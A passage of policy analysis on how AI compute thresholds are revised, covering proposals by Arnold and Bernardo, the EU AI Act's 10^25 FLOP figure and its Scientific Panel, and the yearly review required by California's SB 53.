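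Letting an agency revise a threshold may face three obstacles. Companies fear that a large or sudden change will upset their plans. Legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, or multiply the number of regulated models a thousandfold. And state agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to choose a good threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with a set procedure, proper notice and a chance to comment, so that updates don't come as a surprise. To prevent overreach, they recommend a purpose clause in the statute that limits what an update may do. It could, for example, confine the law to the most advanced models to date in at least one field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. The statute would also list the data and criteria that the agency must consider. Where agencies are weak, the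 remedy is to name a competent body to make the updates and give it money, data, access to experts and enough capacity to act between reviews.

The purpose clause is the most useful of these ideas because it makes legislators specify which way the threshold should move. If the purpose is to cover the most advanced models, the agency should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If it is to address a named risk, the agency should lower the threshold as that risk takes less compute to create. Their example joins the two purposes with "or", which covers both kinds of error but also gives the agency grounds to move the threshold in either direction. A legislature seriously worried about overreach would have to choose one purpose or set a separate threshold for each.

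Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exemptions to keep old models from accumulating above a fixed threshold. A developer could get one for a model that has been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question, or that people have stopped using. The law could grant exemptions automatically or ask for evidence, and make them temporary or permanent. Exemptions would make a low threshold much less burdensome, and they don't require forecasting how fast compute will grow. They suit open models less well, since a developer can't easily tell what people do with downloaded copies.

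### The European number in December 2026

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that adjusts parts of a law under powers granted by the legislators. The Article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper.

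The Act sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can decide when to act if a law doesn't specify timing. Once the Commission has adopted a delegated act, the European Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

Pressure to change the threshold was already strong in the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral had an interest in this because Epoch estimates that its Mistral Large model is just above the threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission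 planned to brief governments in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which probably helps explain why the amendments of July 2026 did not change the threshold.

In February 2026 the press obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. The list included a delegated act, tentatively planned for 2026, that might revise the compute threshold, according to *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. *AI View* and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) both reported that the Commission had postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models.

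I think the Commission should clarify the designation criteria before it raises the threshold. With a higher threshold, more models will fall below it and be covered only if officials use those criteria to designate them. Raising the threshold without clarifying the criteria would ease the burden on Mistral but do nothing about future models like DeepSeek's.

By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though governments and experts had asked for one. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market without making the law unpredictable.

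The EU has since created something like the standing body that Erben and colleagues had in mind. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises on how to classify models, and its members include specialists in measuring compute. Marius Hobbhahn, whose team proposed the benchmark method for the Joint Research Centre, is a member, as is Bengio. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, pointed to the panel in October when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology.

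The panel is a good start, but it isn't a permanent staff doing continuous assessment, and it only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions. Most members have university jobs, and the February list also put off the rules on paying them. They held a special meeting on 9 October, which the European Commission says covered models escaping human control and how well people can still monitor them. Their second regular meeting followed on 23 November. With such topics on the agenda, the experts may reasonably think the exact position of a compute threshold can wait.

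In early December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, met on 18 November. Uuk lists a review of technological developments, AI literacy and market surveillance among the topics, but not a revision of the threshold. Uuk expects the next meeting in early March. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act this month, it would normally not take effect before March 2027 because of the three-month objection period.

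The delay has done less harm than one might expect, because a threshold that is too low doesn't stop officials from choosing whom to question. In late August the Commission asked for information about safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, had urged the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The delay mainly burdens developers of unremarkable models above the threshold, who owe the full duties whether or not the Commission reads their reports.

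### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, which is weaker than the European power but harder to neglect. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the statute's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology, and report to the legislature. The review therefore covers both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million.

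The statute says the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and hear from academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether the law will cover them. These instructions come close to what Arnold and Bernardo recommended, including stating a purpose for each definition. The definition of frontier models, for instance, is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development.

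But the department can only recommend changes to the two numbers, and the legislature can ignore it. The review also doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the duties themselves. Requiring an ordinary bill for every change prevents overreach by the agency and gives companies advance notice, but it is slow. A bill that follows the first report would probably pass in the autumn of 2027 and take effect in January 2028, more than four years after Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure. New York's identical threshold wouldn't change with it, so a developer might then face two different thresholds.

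Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below SB 53's threshold, although Anthropic is plainly a frontier developer. The company is probably still covered, since a single model above the threshold is enough, but the smaller models wouldn't need the reports that SB 53 requires with each release of a frontier model. If the definition is supposed to cover the frontier, the department has a reason in its first review to recommend a lower threshold or a different measure, even though the growth of the largest training runs would suggest a higher threshold.
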